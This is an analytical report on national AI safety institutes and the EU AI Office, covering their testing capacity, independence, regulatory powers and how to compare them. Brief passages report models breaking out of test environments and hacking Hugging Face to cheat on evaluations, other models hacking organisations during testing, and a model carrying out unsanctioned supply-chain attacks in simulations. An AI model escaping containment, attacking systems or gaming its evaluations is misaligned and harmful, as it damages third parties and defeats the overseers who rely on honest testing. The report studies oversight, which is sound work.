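The definitions do not settle how to count research grants. A grant is neither a measurement nor a rule, and the academics who receive it do not work for the institute, so funding is better treated as support for technical work than as technical work itself. Canada has provided a good deal of this funding. In July 2025 the Canadian and British institutes announced the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI in line with human values. Japan's Cabinet Office put the fund at 3 billion yen, or about £15 million at the exchange rate it used.

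Canada took part in the network's second and third joint testing exercises and wrote the article on how much evaluators should publish. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues had expected Canada to use British and American tests instead of working at the frontier itself. Canada's work since then fits that forecast reasonably well. Its institute combines a research funder with a modest technical body, and a foreign partner would have different reasons to approach each.

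### France, South Korea and India: networks and hosts

In May 2024 Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, and LNE, its national measurement laboratory, announced a joint programme for evaluating general-purpose models. They planned to develop new evaluations, provide the infrastructure for them and hold a regular evaluation campaign. In early 2025 the government brought both into INESIA, together with the national cybersecurity agency and a team of digital experts who assist regulators. INESIA is a network and has no separate legal existence. Its members joined the network's joint tests in 2025.

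The Cabinet Office groups France with the European Union, under a model built on law and market rules. That fits the EU AI Office, which is a regulator, but not INESIA, because a measurement laboratory and a computer science institute do much of its work. INESIA counts as technical when judged by its members, though the small group of officials who coordinate them would look more like a policy body.

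South Korea placed its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. At the launch in November 2024, the director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that the institute was not a regulator, and 24 companies, universities and other organisations formed a consortium around it. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that being part of ETRI also had drawbacks, including too few staff for international work. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reported that, a year after the launch, Kim expected a sharply larger budget for 2026 and planned to spend it on testing capacity.

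The institute's technical programme was visible by January 2026, when it hosted American officials for four days of talks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Korea AISI says its researchers presented tests of AI agents in sealed environments, automatic generation of test questions about these kinds of weapons, and a software platform for running benchmarks and red-teaming at scale. In October they introduced their Japanese counterparts to multimodal red-teaming, or attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text. These presentations are evidence of technical work, though weaker than published results. Since the forecasts and the translation are policy work, South Korea's institute is a mixed body that leans towards the technical.

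An AI safety institute can easily be credited with its host institution's work. ETRI, which hosts South Korea's AI safety institute, announced that Korean researchers had led the creation of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard on testing AI systems, after more than five years' work. The safety institute was less than two years old at the start of 2026, so most of the credit must belong to ETRI. A foreign government that wants help with testing standards might do better to contact ETRI directly.

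India announced its institute in January 2025 and chose a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office coordinates work at universities and other research institutions. The spokes are the technical bodies. The hub chooses subjects, finds money and represents the country, so it is a policy body unless it hires its own testers. India is not among the ten members of the international network, although the network held its fifth meeting there, alongside the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. A foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would need an agreement with at least one spoke, and might also need the hub's consent.

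### Makers and adopters of tests

Araujo and colleagues describe evaluation as a pipeline in which "upstream" institutes make tests and "downstream" institutes adopt tests or findings from elsewhere. In 2024 they placed Britain and the United States upstream and Japan downstream, and expected the EU's resources, talent and access to companies to keep it downstream with Canada.

An adopter that regularly runs someone else's tests on new models, or in new languages, is a technical body even if it never invents a test. Each run produces a new measurement, and the adopter has to decide how to phrase the instructions and how long to let the model work. The network's first joint exercise showed how much such choices can alter a score. An adopter that takes only the findings and passes them on as advice is a policy body.

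What a maker offers its partners is partly the supply of new tests as models outgrow the old ones, and partly an independent check. In 2026 three institutes measured how good GLM-5.2 was at hacking:

| Institute | What it tested | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | narrow hacking tasks | similar to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| CAISI (United States) | a set of hacking evaluations | similar to Claude Opus 4.6 |
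| J-AISI (Japan) | writing attack code | 2.80 out of 16, against 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 |

The British and American institutes both compared GLM-5.2 to the same model, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. The Japanese institute used a different Claude model as its reference point, so its result is harder to compare with theirs, but it also found GLM-5.2 well behind a leading American model. If the institutes did not share most of their tasks, this agreement is more convincing than three runs of one test, because separate tests are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

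Institutes that adopt existing tests can try them in languages that the developers do not speak, and native speakers may notice when translation has made a question easier or harder. They can also repeat a test to check the first result. Some are well placed to get tests into everyday use. More than 30 organisations take part in the Japanese institute's working group on evaluation in areas such as healthcare and robotics, and about ten companies have joined a task force to improve its evaluation tool. The British institute has nothing to gain from building such a group in Japan, because the Japanese institute already knows the companies.

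Japan is now trying to build its own Japanese-language benchmarks for generative AI through a project called JAI-Trust. The project has eight groups, covering bias, harm from conversations with AI, false information, risks in particular fields, jailbreaks, data leaks, agents and security. In October 2026, Japanese and South Korean researchers discussed how to test models across languages and cultures at the first technical workshop between their two institutes. About 30 people attended, and the institutes announced no joint project. Comparing their tests early would take both countries less work than fixing them later if the scores turn out not to be comparable.

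*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended that members specialise according to their expertise, capacity and money. The more mature institutes, including Singapore's, could take on larger responsibilities, while countries such as Kenya and Australia contributed in narrower ways. *AI Safety Institutes*, by Variengien and Martinet, suggested dividing the work by region or subject. Either plan would reduce duplicated effort, but each subject needs at least two capable testers. If only one institute can test for biological risks, the others will rely on its results without being able to find its mistakes.

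### Should a small country have its own testers?

A small country has good reasons to spend most of its money on policy work. Technical work is expensive, mainly because of the staff it needs. CSIS found in 2024 that most institutes had around $10 million a year, while the British one had about £50 million. Running a finished test can be cheap, as it was with Zero Energy, but building one can take months of specialist work, and a country can avoid that larger expense by waiting for others to build the tests.

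Experts are scarce as well as expensive. Variengien and Martinet note that institutes compete for engineers with very well-funded AI companies. Even in Japan, one of the world's largest economies, the institute has difficulty hiring, which it blames partly on civil-service employment conditions. A committee of the governing party proposed letting it pay more than the civil service does. A country with a tenth of Japan's population would find hiring even harder.

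Money and talent would not guarantee access to unreleased models. Most of the leading developers are American, and if the British institute can lose their cooperation within weeks, a newer and smaller one has little reason to expect better.

A model that can break into a network in London can break into a similar one in Nairobi, so Kenya gains little by repeating the British test. But no foreign institute will explain to Kenyan hospitals and banks what the result means for their systems and laws. A small institute that works mostly on policy could therefore do more good by translating findings, issuing guidance and joining international talks than by running a laboratory that is always a year behind.

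An institute with no testers cannot properly judge the evidence it receives. When the Singaporean and American teams first got different mathematics scores for the same model in 2024, an official who saw only the two figures could not have known which to believe. Tracing the difference took people who run such tests. Technically literate staff who do not run tests can still ask sensible questions about a published result, such as whether the safeguards were on or how long the model had to work, and can find weaknesses that the testers disclosed. They are unlikely to find a fault that the testers overlooked.

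The providers of evidence also have interests. Developers sell the models they test, and the US centre has a duty to defend American companies abroad. That doesn't make the centre's measurements of Chinese models wrong, and the British institute reached much the same conclusion about GLM-5.2. But a government deciding whether to allow a Chinese or an American model into its public services has good reason to want a check that neither country controls.

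A small country needs testers, as the reply says, but not necessarily an institute the size of Britain's. A few people who can rerun other institutes' tests would meet most of the need. They could use free software such as Britain's Inspect, and Variengien and Martinet suggest that richer institutes lend staff and share tools. The lack of access to unreleased models would matter less for this work, because anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. A small team could start with one that the British and American institutes have already tested. If the team's results matched theirs, it would have some grounds for trusting their reports on closed models it cannot test, and if not, it could ask them about the specific differences.

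## Whether the body that tests models should also make policy

A government that employs people who can test frontier models has to choose whether they should also advise ministers, write guidance for companies, decide which models count as dangerous, or enforce the law. Britain and the United States had their institutes test models and write guidance but gave them no powers over companies. The European Union put testers and enforcers in one office. China's internet regulator, which is outside the international network, also reviews models and makes rules for them. Events in London, Washington and Brussels in 2026 were the first serious test of the arguments for and against combining these jobs.

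### The argument for separation

The case for keeping testers away from rules and penalties has four premises:

- Testers need companies to cooperate voluntarily, and companies cooperate more readily with people who cannot punish them.
- Few people can do this work, and time they spend on legal procedure is lost to testing.
- Models change within months, so testers have to work faster than a regulator's procedures allow.
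- Governments and companies will only act on a finding if they don't suspect that someone shaped it to suit a policy.

Araujo and colleagues advise institutes to be transparent, keep to technical work and leave regulation to other agencies, which the institutes can advise. They also concede that a single agency with both jobs might write sounder rules, because it would understand the technology and what industry needs. In October 2024, when the EU's enforcement powers over frontier developers were almost two years away, they did not settle which arrangement was better overall.

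### Access to unreleased models

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in 2024 although it could not penalize them, which supports the premise that companies cooperate more readily with testers who lack that power. A company that shows an unreleased model to a regulator may be giving it evidence for a fine. If the testers can only write a report, the company risks embarrassment at worst, and it may learn of a flaw in time to fix it.

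But companies can withdraw access they give voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to withhold new models from the British institute. Araujo and colleagues also suggest that companies cooperate partly because they fear being compelled to. If so, a tester without powers of its own works best when another body has them. The tester's reliance on goodwill is a reason to separate it from the regulator, but it doesn't justify having no regulator.

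*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) draws a comparison with cars. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. It can do both testing and rule-making partly because anyone can buy a car. Anyone can likewise download an open-weight model. The premise that testers need developers' cooperation therefore matters most for unreleased models, which governments most want to see.

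### Experts and speed

Testers are scarce even in large organisations. A Commission official told Soares (2026) that the EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If the safety team also had to draft legal decisions, it would test fewer models.

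Splitting the work between two agencies doesn't create more experts. A regulator without its own experts cannot judge a company's evidence, so it has to hire from the same small pool or borrow from the institute. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as smaller still. Because testers are scarce, their time should be protected, but a director can do that within one organisation by giving the legal work to lawyers, without dividing the testers between two agencies.

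The premise about speed is more convincing. Araujo and colleagues note that procedure matters more as an agency gets closer to decisions about budgets, benefits or appointments, because it then has to show that it is fair. A regulator that can fine a company has to give reasons, hear the company's answer and expect a challenge in court. The British institute published its Zero Energy results less than three weeks after it finished testing. No regulator could or should impose a penalty that fast. But the results came out after the model's launch, too late for the public to have any say.

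### Industry influence and findings without consequences

Separating testing from policy protects findings against the suspicion that they serve a government, but not against the suspicion that they serve the companies. Araujo and colleagues report two criticisms of this kind. One is that close relations with leading developers give officials the wrong incentives, especially when the commitments they oversee came from industry. The other is that voluntary testing reduces support for effective regulation.

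An institute that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Without falsifying anything, its testers could choose a milder test, publish late or leave out the finding the company minds most, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

The British institute published the Zero Energy results, which is some evidence against this worry. The evidence is weak, though, because the results supported OpenAI's own warning about its models. Publishing a finding that the developer disputed would be stronger evidence of independence.

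An accurate finding may also change very little, because neither the British institute nor the American centre can make a developer delay a launch. Defenders of separation can reply that the tester need not be the one who acts. After Zero Energy, Britain's cyber security authority did urge organisations to reassess their defences, but that was advice to the potential victims. A separate tester can do little more than warn unless another body has the power to impose consequences on developers and a duty to take the results into account.

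### Duplication

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, are preparing AI standards, so an institute that writes standards may repeat their work. Araujo and colleagues warn that overlap can add bureaucracy and leave it unclear who is responsible, but they suggest that some redundancy is useful as an extra line of defence.

Whether duplication is a problem depends on the task. A second test of the same model can expose a mistake in the first, but a second set of rules may leave a company unable to comply with both. Duplication is therefore a good reason not to give an institute rule-making work that another body already does, but a poor reason not to have another tester.

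Combining the two jobs also makes it harder for institutes in different countries to share information. Araujo and colleagues ask how information about models will flow when one institute only does research and another belongs to a regulator. A developer that shows the UK institute a weakness in confidence may fear that the EU regulator will hear of it and open a case. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the international network could have levels of membership, with core members seeing the most information and accepting limits on their role. The EU might then have to choose between full access to its partners' findings and free use of its own regulatory powers.

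### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU AI Office is the clearest case of combination. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Christoph sets out the powers article by article:

| Article | Power |
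|---|---|
| 91 | Demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

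For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3% fine would be more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas the EU's data protection law relies on national authorities, some of which have enforced it slowly and inconsistently.

Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, raises an alert about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Competition regulators in Brussels have long used a similar procedure.

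The office can also reward cooperation. Companies that sign its code of practice can expect the office to trust them more and ask them fewer questions than companies that don't. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, but Meta has not.

The Scientific Panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to support its scientific work, including testing. These outsiders partly address the complaint that one office both investigates and judges, because they can challenge the office's evidence without depending on the office for their careers.

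The office's weak point is its small staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, close to the Commission's figure of 38 for the safety team. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that another 38 people would begin monitoring companies. Soares notes that the Commission had only proposed these posts and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

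Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office's workload has since grown. Under a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, the office alone oversees AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains.

### The first months of EU enforcement

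The powers took effect just after the kind of incident they were meant to address. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reported that the models did this to cheat on their evaluation. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

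The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler describes the office's earlier supervision as "very cooperative".

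The Commission's language hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for developers "to get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

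In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the EU AI Office had asked the companies for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 24 November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) covered the Commission's questions to the two companies and an appeal by civil society groups for full enforcement.

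News coverage up to then mentions no fine, recall or compulsory evaluation. This is not yet a sign of timidity, since, as Christoph points out, the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, also brought no fines in their first year.

So far, the main benefit of combining the two roles is that the office could insist on answers when voluntary disclosure fell short, whereas a tester relying on voluntary cooperation would have had to accept what it was given. There is little sign that the new powers have driven the companies away, since Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with both.

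However, legal powers apply only to what the law covers, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during its developer's own tests. The British institute, which relies on goodwill, can ask a company about anything, though it may get no answer. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", as Gao (高, 2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An office can make little use of the power to demand information if it doesn't know what to ask about.

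Enforcement also draws the office's findings into trade politics. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. If the office found an American model dangerous, people in Washington could dismiss the finding as part of that dispute, however good the tests were. They would find it harder to dismiss the same result from Britain's institute, which cannot fine companies.

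### The American centre and the White House

An institute without regulatory powers can still lose its independence to politicians. The US centre belongs to NIST, a measurement agency, but this did little to protect its independence from the White House in 2026.

The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why.

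Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters, citing the news site The Information, had described a plan for three senior officials at the centre to report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

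The administration's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Test results are of little use if they arrive after a decision has been made. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

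Critics fear that the White House will politicise judgements on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, or that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

The evidence so far favours the critics but doesn't settle the matter. In November the money was still only a possibility, whereas publication had already stopped. But Congress was asking about the halt in August, before the October plan became public. Departing staff and the lack of a permanent director could explain the halt just as well as political pressure. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Whatever the cause, outsiders can no longer tell whether an American test found nothing or officials chose not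 to disclose what it found.

A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law, so that a Commerce Secretary could not simply abolish it. The bill would also rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June.

The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts. A legal basis and more money would make the centre harder to neglect, but neither would guarantee that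 it could publish an unwelcome result.

### The British institute by comparison

The British institute is formally closer to politicians than the American one because it is a directorate of a ministry, with no separate agency in between. It has nevertheless kept publishing.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | directorate of the science and technology ministry | unit of NIST, in the Commerce Department |
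| Annual budget | about $80 million, by the Associated Press's ratio | $10 million |
| Staff | more than 200 (September 2025) | around a dozen (autumn 2024) |
| Head in late 2026 | chief executive | acting director |
| Reports on particular models in late 2026 | continuing | halted |

The American staff figure is old, and the centre may have grown before its recent departures. Even so, the funding gap is large enough to affect independence as well as the amount of testing. An institute with several teams can carry on after losing a few people, but moving three senior officials to another office may remove most of the leadership of a very small one.

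British ministers have interfered in one sense, by narrowing what the institute studies when they renamed it in 2025. There is no comparable public sign that they decide which findings it may publish, and the Zero Energy report was unflattering to a company that any government would like to attract. Elected politicians have every right to choose what the institute studies, since they fund the work and are accountable for the risks. Withholding findings is much more damaging, because it gives people reason to doubt even the published results.

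This freedom rests mostly on custom, however. A future minister could end it without changing the institute's place in government.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a classified process for assessing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The order combines these roles more closely than the EU does.

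A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks developers who have volunteered for the scheme to give it access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The voluntary tests of hacking ability that the White House completed in August appear to be part of this scheme, and according to Reuters, the US centre also has a role in the administration's testing framework.

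Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that if the same official sets the standard and applies it, nobody outside with the right expertise can catch a mistake. A threshold that is too high would let a dangerous model through without early scrutiny, and the public would never know. The order also gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company the government turned down could not show that the decision was wrong.

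Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers would know how to stay just below a published threshold and detailed test results could help attackers. But secrecy also makes a second opinion more valuable, since the usual outside critics can't provide one.

As a remedy, Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency.

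The research centres are a sensible choice because they have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on AI developers for money. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already have government contracts.

The assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They would probably catch a technical error, but they might be slow to challenge a threshold that suited the department. Published criteria for trusted partners would do more for public confidence, because a rejected company, a journalist or a member of Congress could check each decision against them.

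### Which tasks to combine

Testing and non-binding work that draws on the same knowledge are better done together, since people who have run a test know best what its result means. An institute can develop methods, fund research, advise ministers and compare results with foreign partners without giving its testers a reason to distort their measurements. It can also write voluntary guidance, as long as another body decides whether to make any of it compulsory.

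The same organisation can test models and enforce rules, but under stricter conditions. Companies need a way to challenge decisions, outside experts need to see the evidence, and the people who measure a model should not set the fine. The EU meets these conditions reasonably well on paper, with separate teams for safety and compliance, an independent panel, and fines that the Commission imposes and companies can contest in court. It will be clearer whether these safeguards work after the first compulsory evaluation. A country with little market power would probably learn more through voluntary cooperation, because developers could easily ignore its threats, whereas they are unlikely to leave the EU to avoid its testers.

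A body that tests models should not also have to promote an industry. As long as the US centre has to defend American companies abroad while testing their Chinese competitors' models, foreign governments will reasonably want another institute to confirm its findings, as Britain's institute did for GLM-5.2.

The job of setting a danger threshold should also be separate from the job of deciding in private which models have crossed it. The NSA could keep its threshold classified and still let someone with a security clearance from outside the Defense Department check individual decisions.

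An institute's independence probably depends most on who controls publication. Its agreements with developers could set a date for publishing a summary of every test, leaving out only dangerous details and trade secrets. Ministers and companies would then have to object openly if they wanted to block a summary. Congress could write the same rule into the House bill, which might do more for the American centre's credibility than the extra $10 million a year.

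## Criteria for comparing institutions across countries

Officials who want a foreign partner for AI safety work have to decide which institutions to consider, and then how well each one suits the planned work. A regulator without a laboratory may be worth considering but still be the wrong partner for a hacking test. A university group that could run the test may lack the authority to sign an agreement between governments.

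### Which bodies belong in the comparison

Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, looked for Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American institutes. They included a body if it met both of these conditions:

- It performs at least one core function: research (including safety evaluations), standards or cooperation. If such work is not most of what the body or one of its units does, there must be repeated evidence of it, such as several publications or project announcements.
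- It has a government link, meaning that it belongs to the state or has close ties to it.

The requirement for repeated evidence matters most for large organisations. A laboratory that publishes hundreds of papers a year will eventually produce one on AI safety, perhaps because a single researcher took an interest. Several papers or projects suggest that the organisation itself has decided to work on the subject. A specialised unit can also qualify through its own work, even if it is a small part of its host. South Korea's institute would qualify this way, although its host laboratory, ETRI, mostly does other work.

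Elmgren and Guest require a government link because official bodies are more likely to influence policy and are natural partners for government institutes. The second reason is stronger, since an agreement between governments needs an official body on each side. Influence depends less on official status. For example, Yoshua Bengio, an academic, chaired the scientific report that 30 jurisdictions commissioned, and he probably reaches more ministers than most government laboratories do.

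A body that passes both tests is a functional counterpart, meaning that it does similar work, whatever its name or status. The tests are easy to pass. China's internet regulator passes them, for example, though few foreign institutes would choose it as a partner.

### Eight criteria for judging the match

The three core functions indicate what kind of work a body does, but not how well it does it or who controls the results. A partner needs to know about eight things:

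| Criterion | What to find out | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function mix | how the work divides between research, standards and cooperation | a year's output, sorted by type | a mission statement |
| Risks covered | which dangers the tests and guidance address | test questions and categories | the word "safety" in a title |
| Technical capacity | what the body's own staff can measure | original results, number of testers, computing power | total staff or budget |
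| Access to models | which unreleased models it can test, and how thoroughly | recent pre-deployment tests | signed agreements |
| Policy influence | whether officials act on its advice | rules or purchases that depend on its findings | meetings with ministers |
| Legal powers | what it can compel | the law, and cases in which the body has used it | warnings in speeches |
| Independence | who can change or suppress a finding | published results that a sponsor or developer would dislike | a formal place outside a ministry |
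| Openness | what outsiders can check | methods, results and admitted faults | a long list of publications |

Staff numbers are weak evidence for comparing institutions. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave the British institute roughly 100 employees. UK AISI itself lists more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy, and Japan's Cabinet Office put the British institute's total at more than 200. The Star's figure probably covers only technical staff, so comparing it with the EU AI Office's total of 145 would wrongly suggest that the EU office had more testers.

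Policy influence is the hardest criterion to judge from outside. In September 2026 the British government made Jade Leung vice-chair of its AI Security Institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The appointment and the letter suggest that ministers hear the institute's advice, but don't show whether they follow it.

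According to NIST, the US centre has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying. If a poor result stopped a purchase, outsiders could see that the centre had influenced the decision.

The best sign of an institute's independence is that it publishes unwelcome findings. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Such attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. The institute published this even though OpenAI was reportedly planning to withhold new models from it, so the finding is better evidence of independence than the Zero Energy results.

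### Four bodies compared

The table compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and the EU AI Office on these criteria as of late 2026, except where it gives an earlier date.

| | UK institute | US centre | Japan's institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function mix | mostly research, with some guidance and grants | testing and voluntary standards | guides and standards, with some testing | enforcement and codes of practice, with little research |
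| Risks covered | hacking, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, influence on people | hacking, chemical and biological weapons, backdoors in foreign models | attack code, bias, false information, data leaks | large-scale harm from advanced models, plus duties such as copyright |
| Technical capacity | more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | small staff, $10 million a year | about 30 staff in spring 2026, growing quickly | 38 safety staff (July 2026) |
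| Access to models | before release, voluntary and sometimes uncertain | before release, voluntary | agreements with two developers, but no published sign of early access | can demand it, including source code |
| Policy influence | advisers close to the prime minister | growing White House involvement | supports ministries and helps draft national standards | shapes how companies comply with EU law |
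| Legal powers | none | none | none | information, evaluations, recalls and fines, through the Commission |
| Independence | inside a ministry, but publishes unwelcome findings | must also defend American companies abroad | in an agency under the economy ministry | inside the EU executive, with an outside scientific panel |
| Openness | results, methods and software tools | methods, and results mainly on Chinese models | guides, a tool and some test scores | public code of practice, but no compulsory evaluation reported by late November |

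Britain's advantage in technical capacity extends beyond staff to computing power and tools. UK AISI reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It has also shared its tools, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that non-profit groups around the world have adopted them. Recent additions include Transect, which helps testers follow what an agent did, and optstop, which helps them decide where to use computing power.

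The American centre is more open than recent headlines suggest, but only on some subjects. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. If so, the order explains the halt better than a shortage of staff does.

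Yet NIST lists several later publications, including an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the joint test with Britain, advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and the draft guide to measuring uplift. The list has no assessment since the 2025 renaming that mainly concerns an American model. A foreign government can therefore learn a good deal about the centre's methods and about Chinese models, but American models appear mostly as points of comparison. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework in September.

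Comparisons of access also need care. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre has renegotiated its older partnerships with developers to match the commerce secretary's instructions, so a partner relying on a description of the 2024 agreements could be wrong about what they now allow. The centre's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, so a partner wanting to discuss the most sensitive results on hacking would probably have to approach the National Security Agency.

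Independence from companies is harder to score. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The company may simply want competent testers, and the centre needs the funds. But a body whose budget depends partly on lobbying by a developer it tests has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

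### How the ranking changes with the purpose

No body in the table is best overall. On this evidence, a reasonable order for five different purposes would be:

| Purpose | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a hacking test for unreleased models | UK | US | Japan | EU |
| Getting a developer's documents after an incident | EU | UK | US | Japan |
| Writing voluntary guidance for companies | US | Japan | UK | EU |
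| Testing everyday safety in Asian languages | Japan | UK | EU | US |
| Checking an American model for a third country | UK | Japan | EU | US |

The ranking for the hacking test depends on technical capacity and access to unreleased models. Legal powers matter far more after an incident. The EU AI Office then ranks first because it can demand documents that the others can only request. The British and American institutes come next because they have closer relationships with developers.

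The American centre leads on voluntary guidance because it belongs to NIST, whose documents companies and foreign agencies already use. The EU AI Office ranks last on this criterion because its code of practice is tied to European law, which makes the code useful to companies that sell in Europe but complicates its use for those that don't.

The American centre ranks last on languages because it apparently took no part in the network's later joint exercises. It also ranks last as a judge of American models, because its duty to defend American companies outweighs its technical skill. The lower rankings are less certain than first place. Japan's institute, for example, could overtake the American centre on hacking tests if it builds a strong team with its new funding.

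An institution looking for a partner should first rule out any body that lacks something essential, then compare the rest. Adding up points across all eight criteria gives poor answers, because a body with no testers could score enough on law and policy to be chosen as a testing partner. For example, if each criterion were worth up to three points, the EU AI Office would get three for legal powers and the British institute none, although the power to fine companies doesn't help build a simulated network.

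### Common errors

An institution's name is a poor guide to its work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the American centre would keep developing guidance and running evaluations after it lost "safety" from its title. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that the official name of Japan's institute is the English phrase "AI Safety Institute" spelled out in Japanese characters. Yet that institute initially ruled out research and development. Searching only for the phrase would also miss the EU AI Office.

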